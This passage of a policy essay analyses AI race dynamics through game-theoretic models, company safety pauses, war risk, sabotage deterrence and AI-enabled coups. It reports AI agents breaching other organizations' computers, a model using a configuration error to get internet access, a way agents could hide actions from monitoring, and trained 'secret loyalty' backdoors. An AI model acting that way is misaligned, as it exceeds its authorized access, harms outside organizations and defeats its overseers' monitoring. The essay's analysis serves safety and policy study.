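In the first row, two teams that know nothing about either team's capability both choose complete safety, but they would choose less if *µ* were any lower. If each team knows only its own capability, it sets its safety level at half that capability. The winner's capability averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3 and the chance of disaster is 1/3. If both capabilities are public, the leader's safety equals its lead, so a leader ahead by 0.3 runs a 70% risk of disaster. The lead is large enough for complete safety only one time in four.

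Enmity and extra rivals usually make the race more dangerous. More surprisingly, so does information, because knowing that a rival is close behind gives a team a reason to cut corners. Extra rivals can occasionally make the race safer when teams know only their own capability, because the weak teams take the risks and a weak team seldom wins against many others. With *µ* = 4 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

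Critics of dominance over China can cite this model on the danger of a close race between enemies. Advocates can reply that, under its formula for public information, a leader is safer the further ahead it is.

### What later models change

Armstrong and colleagues assume that teams choose once, at the same time, so they can't respond to one another. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that they also assume a disaster harms everyone equally. *To regulate or not* (2019) instead assumes that a developer that skips safety risks only its own gains, which gives selfish developers much more reason to be careful. Real accidents could be of either sort, since a data leak mainly hurts the company responsible and its customers, while a superintelligence out of control could hurt everyone.

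*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate that neither firm controls. Whenever the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, and a leader goes some distance past the safe level, then stops until safety research or its rival catches up. If the danger is intermediate, the firms may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other.

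An example with invented numbers illustrates how high the risk must be for firms to hold back. Suppose both firms' profits would grow by 8% a year if they raced and by 4% if they kept pace with safety research. Two firms level with each other at the edge of safety would then both prefer to hold back only if racing carried a constant risk of disaster of more than about 4% a year. Most people would want them to hold back at a much lower risk, but the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model care only about their own profits.

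The model also qualifies the result about information. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that abandons restraint can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Teams that choose only once can use information about rivals only to decide how many corners to cut, but teams that can respond to one another can also use it to detect when a rival has abandoned restraint.

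*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) estimates how much faster three American laboratories would develop AI than they would under a rule that bound all three. The model covers the period from when AI automates the engineering in AI research to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. It leaves out foreign rivals.

The three laboratories in Gan's model discount the future by 0.25% a month. If they chose their speed together, they would accept another month's delay whenever it cut the total hazard by at least 0.25 points. (The hazard is roughly the percentage chance of catastrophe when that chance is small.) A laboratory choosing alone counts only a third of the hazard it creates, so it requires a cut three times as large, 0.75 points. Arriving earlier also improves its chance of taking the market from the other two, which raises the required cut by another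 7.5 points. It therefore accepts a month's delay only if that cuts the hazard by at least about 8.3 points, 33 times the cut the three would require together.

In Gan's main case, the racing laboratories get through the period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The common rule would stretch it to 69 months and lower the chance to 6%. Gan assumes the 75%, borrowing it from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and also assumes how hard the laboratories race. If the chance at full speed is only 25%, the common rule lowers it to about 4%. In both cases there is a large gap between what one laboratory would accept and what all three would accept, though the numbers are not forecasts.

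An experiment also suggests that competition makes people less cautious. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants chose between safe and unsafe development, and the researchers varied the risk that the unsafe choice posed to the person making it. Falling behind led participants to choose unsafe development. A game between two people is weak evidence about companies or governments. But if they behave similarly, a wide American lead could make America more careful and China less careful. Armstrong and colleagues leave this out because in their model only the winner can cause a disaster.

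### Safety research when nobody can stop

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing also makes safety research less useful. They draw on the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who distinguishes a developer's *safety range*, the level of capability it can develop or deploy safely, from its *capability frontier*, the level it has reached so far. Development is safe as long as the frontier stays within the range. Safety research extends the range, while ordinary AI research advances the frontier.

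Much safety research tries to establish how capable a model is and how capable it can become before its developer can no longer keep it safe. Researchers test, for example, whether a model can help with dangerous tasks or is pursuing aims of its own. If the tests show that the next model would exceed the safe limit, the developer has to be able to stop, or it will build a model it knows is dangerous. Methods for using an untrustworthy AI safely also depend on being able to stop, because they work only up to a certain level of capability.

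Racing also leaves less time for safety research. Suppose it doubles the speed of AI progress, so that each generation of models is the best available for six months instead of twelve. A safety team that completes ten studies a month then finishes 60 on each generation instead of 120. The company could compensate by doubling the team, but in a race it has a strong reason to use its people and chips to make better models instead.

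If developers can complete 120 safety studies per generation of AI at a slower pace but only 60 when racing, the slower pace changes the outcome only if making a generation safe takes between 60 and 120 studies. A generation that needs 40 will be safe at either pace, and one that needs 500 will be unsafe at both. Nobody knows how hard alignment is, so Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it unwise to act as though it were easy.

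Going slowly also carries a risk, because the developer spends more months running systems that may already be dangerous. In Gan's model, slowing down makes a catastrophe more likely if nobody learns anything about safety in the extra time.

Researchers at AI companies can't do all of this work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that aligned AI could still help a bad actor, and that laws and treaties take time. Legislators can't speed up their deliberations to match faster progress in AI.

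### Spending a lead on safety

Advocates of racing reply that alignment research depends on frontier models. Researchers can't be sure a method that works on a weak model will work on a much stronger one. Strong models can also do some of the research, and both OpenAI and Google DeepMind have made plans that rely on this. If safety research advances only when AI does, slowing AI development would also slow safety research.

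Some evidence supports this reply. In autumn 2026 OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments, and they found previously unknown software flaws, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. Weaker agents might have missed them. But the reply doesn't defeat the argument about time, because getting a better model sooner doesn't give researchers longer to study it if its successor also arrives sooner. The reply supports building a strong model and then pausing, which is hard to do in a race.

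Another reply is that somebody will build powerful AI anyway, so it had better be somebody careful. Anthropic has long justified building frontier models partly in this way. The argument works only if the careful developer is likely enough to win. Suppose a careless laboratory working alone would run a 20% risk of catastrophe. A careful laboratory with a 10% risk then joins the race, and the competition raises the careless laboratory's risk to 30%. If each is equally likely to win, the overall risk is still 20%, so the careful laboratory lowers the risk only if it has a better than even chance of winning.

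The same reasoning applies to America and China. In the government test that Anthropic cites, American models were much better than DeepSeek's at refusing malicious requests, so American companies may well be more careful about misuse. There is no comparable evidence about which country would be better at keeping control of a superintelligence.

Aschenbrenner makes the most important reply in favor of dominance, arguing that a two-year lead would give America time to work on safety. Armstrong and colleagues' formula supports this argument, and so does common sense, since a country that is far ahead can slow down without losing its lead.

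But the leader also has to be willing to stop. OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by 2023 to a team working on aligning superintelligence. It disbanded the team in 2024, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a report that it never kept the promise. OpenAI was among the leaders at the time, so it had some room to be careful, but it apparently preferred to use the computing power for other things.

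A leader is most likely to give up some of its lead to work on safety if it believes the danger is serious and knows roughly how far ahead it is. Neither condition clearly holds in Washington. Trump has called AI takeover a hoax, and the people Qian asked there couldn't say how large a lead would make it safe to slow down. The leader also has to be able to slow down without a rival overtaking it. American companies share the lead over China, so one that pauses may lose its place to another long before China catches up.

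### Pledges, accidents and pauses in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. This is close to Armstrong and colleagues' formula, in which the leader takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks. It is also among the clearest evidence that competition erodes caution, because Anthropic takes the danger seriously.

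Gan's model is a partial defence of Anthropic. If one of the three laboratories slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut the share of their compute used for capability research only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction under the common rule. By that estimate, a lone pause would do some good, but the company would give up its place in the market for a fairly small part of the common rule's benefit.

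In the summer, two companies disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organizations' computers during tests. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, a research group that evaluates AI, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during tests that people had set up wrongly, according to Anadolu Agency. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

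It is hard to say whether racing caused these failures. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, and had not monitored all the training and testing in which models used tools. The company has since extended the monitoring, which uses about a fifth as much compute as the work being monitored. A company under less pressure might have devoted that compute to monitoring earlier, but it might also have failed to foresee the problem.

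Both companies then slowed down. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped one kind of training on models it meant to release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models for 11 days. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

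These decisions are good evidence that a company will sometimes stop while its rivals carry on. No law required them, and OpenAI wrote that its new security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". One reason may be that firms hold back when the danger looks high enough, as they do in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

But OpenAI's two training pauses came after the accidents and lasted only 25 days in total, between a tenth and a fifth of the four to eight months by which America leads China. They probably delayed OpenAI by less than that, since other research continued. The accidents also put OpenAI at risk of legal trouble and losing customers, so it had selfish reasons to stop, like the developers in *To regulate or not*. A company would have a weaker selfish reason to stop if the harm fell mostly on other people.

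Outsiders also find it difficult to judge when a company is ready to resume. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting the safeguards it was using, but they had not verified this.

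### China or the company next door

The events of 2026 fit pressure from other American companies at least as well as pressure from China, which advocates of dominance usually blame for the hurry. OpenAI did not mention China or any other rival in its statement on its August pause. The condition in Anthropic's new policy, as Semafor reported it, applies to competitors in general. A company can pause for two weeks and stay ahead of a rival several months behind, but it could lose its lead over one that is only a few weeks behind.

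A larger lead over China wouldn't necessarily make American AI safer. If chip controls put China two years behind, OpenAI and Anthropic would still be competing with each other, and neither could spend those two years on safety without losing customers to the other. Something would have to slow all the American companies at once. Dario Amodei attempted this in September when he called for companies to slow down.

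The companies' main joint commitment so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed with Trump on 29 September. It is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company promises to monitor its models for dangerous behaviour, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties.

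On 3 December the companies agreed on a timetable with Trump's AI task force. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that they would form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, and have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They would also "aim" to have the board committees meet by then. It is too early to tell whether the accord has changed how they work.

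The accord also puts no limit on speed, which Gan thinks greatly weakens it. Suppose the audits led every laboratory to raise the share of its compute spent on safety from 5% to 25%. In Gan's main case, the laboratories would also raise the share spent on capability research from 50% to 75%, because greater safety makes speed less dangerous. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. With the same safety effort and a common limit on speed, it would be about 4%. The size of the difference depends on Gan's assumptions, but it is plausible that laboratories would use some of the extra safety to go faster, as drivers sometimes do with better brakes.

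A stricter agreement could conflict with competition law, under which agreements between rivals to hold back are suspect. Gan notes that even the accord's regular meetings to set standards may raise antitrust concerns. The government could avoid that problem by imposing a limit itself.

Measures that slow the race between American companies can also make the race with China harder to win. In Gan's model, the laboratories would slow to the common pace without any rule if each published its discoveries immediately, because none could get ahead. But Chinese companies would read the discoveries too. Keeping them secret protects America's lead, but it also hides the companies' progress from one another, which makes restraint harder to sustain if Fudenberg and Koh are right. A single auditor with access to every company could check, without publishing anything useful to Beijing, that all of them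 were holding back. Under the accord, however, each company hires its own auditor and does not have to publish the results.

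## How racing affects the risk of war

A race to superintelligence could lead to war even if nobody finished it. In their October 2026 paper on the "triple risk" of an AI race, Rendall and colleagues argue that the United States could lose a race it had done most to start, or provoke a war with China that turned nuclear. Earlier arms races carried both of these risks. The third risk is new, and they think it could be far worse: humans could lose control of a superintelligence, whichever country builds it. They want the United States to work on AI safety, both alone and with China, and to avoid pushing China into a race it doesn't yet appear to be running.

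The danger of war comes largely from how much a country would gain by winning the AI race, because a larger gain gives its rival more reason to stop it by force.

### Attack or espionage

Katzke and Futerman assume, as advocates of racing do, that AI would give the winner a decisive military advantage. They also assume that governments know this and care above all about surviving. If America is ahead, China's leaders expect their nuclear weapons to stop protecting them once the American project succeeds. Fighting would be hopeless after that, so they have to use force before the project succeeds or not at all. Analysts disagree about whether AI could really cancel a nuclear deterrent, but the danger arises if China's leaders believe it could.

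Katzke and Futerman imagine a rival launching a limited attack on American data centres and chip factories, short of all-out war, using cyberweapons, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons. The attacker would hope that America would rather lose its lead than risk its cities. China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, but that promise doesn't cover a cyberattack or a conventional missile.

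China could also try to steal the technology. If it succeeds, America loses the lead it was racing for. If American security prevents the theft, China can't catch up that way and has more reason to attack. Tight security might also make an attack easier, because concentrating the project in a few guarded sites leaves fewer targets to hit.

The two cases could overlap. A spy might learn that America was months from success without stealing the model. China would then know that it was about to lose and have no way to catch up, which is probably the most dangerous combination.

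China's leaders might accept a greater risk of nuclear war to stop America from gaining a decisive advantage if they think that advantage is likely. Suppose, using invented numbers, that they count living at America's mercy as a loss of 50 and a nuclear war as a loss of 100. If they think America has an 80% chance of gaining the advantage, waiting carries an expected loss of 40. An attack that halved America's chance would be worth it to them if it carried less than a 25% risk of nuclear war. If they thought America had only a 10% chance, the same attack would be worth it only if that risk were below about 2.6%.

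### Three ways out

Katzke and Futerman think a country could race without a significant risk of war between great powers only if its nuclear-armed rivals had not realised what superintelligence could do, could be misled about the country's progress, or thought their own chances of winning were good enough to make an attack unnecessary.

Katzke and Futerman reply that if China hasn't realised what superintelligence could do, it isn't racing, so America has no reason to race either. This doesn't fully answer Aschenbrenner, who wanted America to hurry in case China realised it later. Evidence from late 2026 suggests that many Chinese officials still don't expect superintelligence to be decisive, but an American race could well change their minds.

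Secrecy also looks hard. Katzke and Futerman point out that a rival could watch a project's electricity use, buildings, supply chains and researchers. This mostly shows that China would notice a large project, though, and America might still hide how close the project was to success. If China could see the data centres but not the results, it would have to guess, and it may think America is closer than it is.

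China may have little reason to risk a war today, because American models are only months ahead and it can reasonably hope to catch up. But a race that close leaves no time to spend on safety. Policies that lengthen the lead, such as chip controls, would give America more time for safety, but they would also give China more reason to attack. This is the best part of Katzke and Futerman's argument, because a longer lead is the usual remedy for a dangerous race.

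Advocates of American dominance could also try to lower the risk of war by making defeat less frightening to China. Aschenbrenner suggests that America promise not to interfere in China's affairs, but only once it is sure to win. By Katzke and Futerman's reasoning, that would be too late, since China would be most tempted to attack just before America won. America would have to make the promise earlier and find some way to make Beijing believe it.

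### Whether leaders would really attack

States have sometimes gone to war because they feared a rival's growing strength. Germany's foreign secretary later said that Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, told him in 1914 that Russia would finish rearming within two or three years and that Germany should fight while it could still win. Historians disagree about how much this fear contributed to the First World War, but it made some German leaders more willing to risk war.

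In 1963 and 1964 American officials studied ways to destroy China's nuclear programme and sounded out the Soviet Union about acting together. President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack in September 1964, and China tested its first bomb a month later. If America wouldn't attack a much weaker country with no nuclear weapons, China seems unlikely to attack America, which has thousands, over AI. But China may have a stronger motive if it fears that American AI would leave it at America's mercy, since few people thought the Chinese bomb would do that to America.

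Rendall and colleagues give further reasons to doubt that a state would attack a rival's AI programme. Superintelligence is still only theoretical, and leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop the programme, and bombing a nuclear power's data centres to prevent what looks like harmless research would be an extraordinary gamble. Yet President Kennedy accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and they think leaders might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion.

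The most detailed study of the question is *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a May 2025 working paper by RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash. It develops a framework of the variables that push states towards preventive war and applies it to AGI. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, examines three scenarios and concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one.

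That finding reverses the usual picture, in which the country that is behind attacks. One possible reason is that a government with AGI would have seen what AGI can do, while a government without it would have to act on a prediction. AGI might also make the attack easier. If so, Chinese leaders have to worry about what America might do after winning, as well as about falling behind. They might worry even if no American leader planned an attack.

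The newsletter Import AI argues that telling governments how powerful AI might become may make an attack more tempting, because war is more likely if leaders believe in very powerful AI. Keeping leaders ignorant would hardly be safer, since they would have no reason to prepare or negotiate. But the risk is a reason to be careful with claims that the winner of the race will rule the world, especially when the evidence is weak.

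### Crises that need no superintelligence

Even if no government plans a preventive war, racing to deploy weaker AI could make an ordinary crisis more dangerous. A nuclear power feels safe if enough of its weapons would survive a surprise attack for it to retaliate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that AI could weaken that confidence by tracking submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by letting autonomous weapons destroy command systems before anyone could react.

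A country that fears losing its weapons has an incentive to put them on higher alert and to launch at the first warning. It may do this even if its rival can't find any of its submarines, because neither side can be sure what the other's AI can do. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, RAND political scientist Karl Mueller stresses this gap between what a rival can do and what a government believes it can do.

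AI could also leave leaders less time to decide. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to travel between continents, so leaders already have very little time to find out whether a warning is false. If one side uses AI to plan and fight faster, the other may let machines make more of its decisions to keep up. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand", a system for launching missiles if an attack killed the leadership, as a precedent for automating nuclear decisions. They think weaker states that were losing ground might find such automation especially attractive. Several governments have promised that humans will stay in charge, and the understanding that America and China reached in autumn 2026 on human control of military decisions may help.

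Machines might sometimes make better decisions than frightened people. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues that found worrying tendencies towards nuclear escalation in language models. Those models are long out of date, so the study is weak evidence of how today's models would behave. A more lasting problem is that an enemy can try to deceive an AI system, and the people relying on it may not notice.

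Wars can also start because both sides expect to win. Even testers who can use both countries' models disagree about how far ahead America is, and intelligence agencies judging secret military systems will probably find it harder to tell. Rendall and colleagues add that a country could enter a crisis without knowing that its rival had broken into its computers. It would then take a firm line because it trusted weapons that might not work.

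AI agents that attack without being told to could make this confusion worse. If the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had instead attacked a Chinese power company during a crisis, Beijing would have had to decide quickly whether to believe it was an accident.

### Taiwan

Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, including those that Nvidia designs, and America might fight to defend it against China. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to become a war.

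Some analysts have hoped that the chip factories would protect Taiwan, because a war would cut off chips that China also needs. American export controls weaken that protection. China now gets few advanced AI chips from Taiwan, so in the AI race it would lose much less than America if the factories stopped. A blockade of Taiwan would slow American AI without a strike on American soil, which makes it a plausible form of the limited attack that Katzke and Futerman describe.

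America's dependence on Taiwanese chips would give a Chinese leader already considering a blockade one more reason to impose it, and to do so before America built enough chip factories at home. Once America had those factories, a blockade would do less damage to its AI, though Taiwan might worry that America had less reason to defend it. This doesn't necessarily mean that China would go to war over chips, since its other industries still use many Taiwanese ones and an invasion could fail. Its claim to Taiwan is also far older than the AI race.

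### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, now at Meta, think that threats of sabotage could prevent a race. In *Superintelligence Strategy* they call this *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), after the Cold War's "mutual assured destruction". *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) summarises the idea as rivals preventively sabotaging any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance.

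A state that saw a rival bid for AI dominance would begin with covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run. If that failed, it could turn to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centres. Every government would expect this, so none would spend a fortune on a project that its rivals would wreck. Hendrycks and his co-authors think sabotaging a rival would be cheaper and more reliable than trying to outrun it.

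MAIM requires a country to attack a rival that hasn't attacked anyone, based on a judgement about what that rival is building. Mutual assured destruction, by contrast, lets a country leave its nuclear missiles in their silos unless it is attacked.

That judgement would be very difficult, because the red line is unclear. A bid for superintelligence uses the same chips and buildings as an ordinary chatbot. If the red line is AI doing AI research, then some American companies may already be close to it. Governments could agree on a figure, but a rival couldn't check it from outside. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that the threat works only if all the important decision-makers believe in it. They recall a worry from the Cuban missile crisis that there is always somebody who doesn't get the word.

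The targets may also become harder to hit. Today the best models need huge data centres, but developers could spread training over many smaller sites. Better algorithms and chips will also reduce the number of data centres needed to reach a given capability. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore expect sabotage to delay superintelligence rather than prevent it permanently.

Their most serious worry is escalation. Even in wartime, cyberattacks have rarely done severe damage to a chosen target, and AI may help companies fix their weaknesses. If sabotage stopped working, a government would have only missiles left, and it might bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed its rival was training a superintelligence there. A victim of covert sabotage who can't tell who did it, or whether it was an accident, may retaliate against the wrong country or not at all.

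MAIM still has some merit, because a delay of a few years would give researchers time to work on alignment and governments time to negotiate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum firmly oppose racing but can't say whether racing or MAIM carries the greater risk of nuclear war. MAIM would also restrain the leader more than the follower, which may be why it appeals less to people who expect America to win.

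Some RAND researchers would rather make states less afraid of a rival's AI progress. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats to attack. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want America to strengthen its AI industry against disruption and develop defences against AI-enabled weapons, without trying either to win the race or to slow it. A country that expected to survive its rival's success would have less reason to attack beforehand. But resilience would not protect a country if superintelligence could defeat every defence.

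### Whether a faster race could be safer

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks that moving quickly could reduce the risk of war. In her essay for the RAND collection, she argues that the riskiest time is before AGI arrives, when governments know that something powerful is coming but can't tell how close their rivals are. She compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty helped produce crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A shorter period would leave fewer chances for such crises.

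She also expects AGI to help. Leaders could use it to simulate a crisis and see how a blockade or sanctions might lead to a wider war. If rival governments ran similar simulations, they might agree about the likely consequences even if they disagreed on other issues.

Whether a shorter race would be safer depends on how much racing raised the risk of war each year. If a slow approach took 20 years and carried a 1% risk of war each year, the total risk would be about 18%. Finishing in five years would cut this to about 5% if the annual risk stayed the same. But if racing raised the annual risk to 4%, the total would be slightly over 18%, no lower than with the slow approach.

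Kreps assumes that governments could follow one another's progress through published tests and the amount of compute in use. She admits that a state could put itself at a disadvantage by being open while its rival is secretive. This is a serious problem because racing gives both sides more to hide. Her case for openness is still stronger than her case for speed, which her Cold War comparison doesn't clearly support. The two superpowers became less likely to misjudge each other partly because they had satellites, a hotline and missiles that could survive an attack, all of which they could also have used at a slower pace.

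### What past arms races and war games show

Researchers have argued for decades about whether arms races cause wars. In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace examined 99 serious disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1965. Of the 28 that took place during an arms race, 23 ended in war, compared with three of the other 71.

Critics objected that Wallace had counted each world war once for every pair of countries that fought in it. In 1983 Paul Diehl used a different method and found that only a quarter of disputes following a mutual build-up led to war, and that 10 of the 13 wars he studied had no such build-up before them. Katzke and Futerman cite a 2005 study in which Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison found that conventional arms races between rivals made both disputes and wars more likely.

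Even a strong correlation between arms races and war wouldn't show that the races cause the wars, because countries also arm when they already expect to fight. The political scientist Charles Glaser argues that many arms races have wasted money and made war more likely, but that building up arms is sometimes a state's best choice, such as when attacking is easier than defending. The historical evidence also comes mostly from countries without nuclear weapons. America and the Soviet Union raced for four decades without fighting each other directly, although they came close. Past arms races therefore give some reason to worry about an AI race, but they don't provide a reliable estimate of the danger.

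Researchers use war games to study how an AI race might unfold. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, draws on 43 sessions of a role-playing game called Intelligence Rising, held over four years. Players acted as governments and AI companies, making decisions as AI grew more powerful, while facilitators worked out the consequences. The facilitators observed that races tended to be destabilising, that cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and that players often reached international agreements that then came under strain.

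In the game, countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict, a finding that Katzke and Futerman use. Gruetzemacher and colleagues explain that a country that is behind "will likely feel justified in launching such attacks" if no treaty already protects its independence from whoever deploys radically transformative AI.

The 43 sessions can't show how likely such a war is. Players knew that transformative AI was possible in the game, so the sessions left out the disbelief that Rendall and colleagues expect from real leaders. Players may also attack more readily because nobody dies in a game. The findings rely on facilitators' observations, and no comparison group played without a race. The sessions do show that people who take the prize seriously can persuade themselves to attack, and that one reason they give is the lack of an earlier promise about what the winner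 would do.

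## Who would hold power after an American victory

The players who attacked in Intelligence Rising had no promise about how the winner would behave. Americans would need such a promise even if their own country won, because an AI that could overpower a nuclear-armed China could probably also overpower the police, the courts and Congress. An American victory would then protect democracy only if the people controlling the AI wanted it to, or if somebody could still force them to protect it.

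### A coup with few accomplices

Aschenbrenner hopes to rely on "the wisdom of the Framers", who wrote the American constitution to keep any one person or body from holding too much power. Katzke and Futerman answer that whoever controlled a superintelligence would have the same decisive advantage over other Americans as over the Chinese. The controller might be one company, one project leader or one part of the national security establishment, and democracy would then depend on the controller's goodwill and competence.

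In a 2024 essay for Isonomia Quarterly, the political scientist Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh examined how a republic could limit such power. They wrote that a superintelligence "would have the powers that humans have traditionally ascribed to gods and God", a line that Rendall and colleagues quote. Liberal democracy grew out of a long effort to limit what rulers can do. Katzke and Futerman, who cite the essay, doubt that any limit would hold against power on that scale. If none did, they think the best anyone could hope for might be "enlightened despotism".

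Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described how a takeover might work in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report for the research organization Forethought. Anyone who seizes power today needs the help of many soldiers and officials, who may refuse. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers held back, which obedient machines would not have done, and enough lawmakers got inside to vote down his decree within hours.

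Davidson and his co-authors worry about several routes to power. A head of state could insist on military AI that is loyal to him personally instead of to the law. An executive or engineer could train a *secret loyalty* into a model, which would behave normally in tests and might pass the loyalty on to the models it helped to build. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to do the work of thousands of expert planners, hackers and propagandists. A secret loyalty needs only software, so it could come much sooner than robots that could replace an army, which no country has yet.

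### Why American control might still be the better risk

If somebody is going to have decisive power, it should be in a country where many people can object. American institutions don't have to be perfect to be preferable to one-party rule. In the United States, reporters can publish what a president or a company wants to hide, courts can stop officials, voters can remove a government, and engineers who object can resign and work for a competitor. In China, the Communist Party commands the army, controls the courts and censors the press. In 2018 the national legislature voted 2,958 to two to abolish the president's two-term limit.

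Suppose an American victory carried a 10% risk of lasting tyranny and a Chinese victory a 60% risk. If each country were equally likely to win, the overall risk would be 35%. A race that raised America's chance of winning to 80% would cut the overall risk to 20%. But if racing also weakened American institutions enough to raise the risk from an American victory to about 29%, the overall risk would return to 35%. This comparison leaves out the possibility that nobody gains decisive power, which might be safer than either victory.

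American checks on power had a small but real test in 2026. Anthropic refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government put the company on a supply chain blacklist, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. The government generally reserves that label for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued in two courts. An appeals court refused to suspend the designation, but a federal judge in the other case paused it, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026).

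A Chinese company could hardly have done this. But in this case, an elected government also punished a company that wouldn't help with surveillance. Competition between companies doesn't solve that problem, because if one company refuses, the government can go to another.

Competition among American companies is also a weaker safeguard than it looks if being first is decisive. If an intelligence explosion could turn a lead of a few months over China into a decisive advantage, it could do the same for one company's lead over its American competitors, giving that company power over them as well. It is therefore hard for advocates to argue both that several companies would keep one another in check and that the first to superintelligence would overpower everybody else. The government could make the leading company share its technology, if it acted in time.

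Drexel wants America to win but isn't satisfied with what it would spread. He thinks American AI companies pay much more attention to ethics than Chinese ones. But he writes that American companies were indispensable in building China's system of high-tech control, and that American tools for deepfakes and political manipulation may already weaken democracy more than they strengthen it. He proposes a presidential council or congressional commission on democratic AI, modelled on George W. Bush's council on bioethics. Such a body could help the country decide what to build, but it would have no power to stop anyone from misusing the technology.

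### Secrecy and speed

Racing China to build AI makes checks on power harder to use. Katzke and Futerman think that racing to build a superintelligence would require building it quickly, in secret and without public input. They want any such AI to put moral or constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, much as a soldier should refuse an illegal order. Engineers, lawyers and philosophers would need time to work out those principles and how to make an AI follow them, and a race may not allow enough of it.

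Secrecy can keep even a conscientious legislator from doing his job. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman was leading an investigation into waste in war spending when his committee began asking about a huge plant in Washington State. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, asked him to leave it alone, and he did. The plant was making plutonium for the Manhattan Project, and Truman got a full account of the project only after he became president in April 1945. Congress recovered its authority the next year, when it took atomic energy away from the Army and gave it to a civilian commission. It might not be able to do the same with a superintelligence, which, unlike an atomic bomb, might be very useful for controlling a legislature.

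Courts may also be too slow. Anthropic's main suit over the blacklist was still going in July, four months after the designation. During an intelligence explosion, AI could change enormously in that time. A judge can act faster in an emergency, as the injunction shows, but only when somebody knows enough about what is happening to sue.

The project would have to keep some secrets, because publishing everything would give China the lead, but it wouldn't have to keep them from Congress. Davidson and his co-authors recommend that several bodies have access to the most capable systems, that independent experts check those systems for secret loyalties, and that developers set clear rules against helping with a coup. More people would then know the project's secrets, which would raise the risk of a leak, but that risk is probably worth accepting if the alternative is trusting a handful of insiders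 completely.

### Who "the West" is

A few American companies own the leading Western models, though advocates often speak of a victory for the West or the free world. In June 2026 America's allies learned that they had little say over those models.

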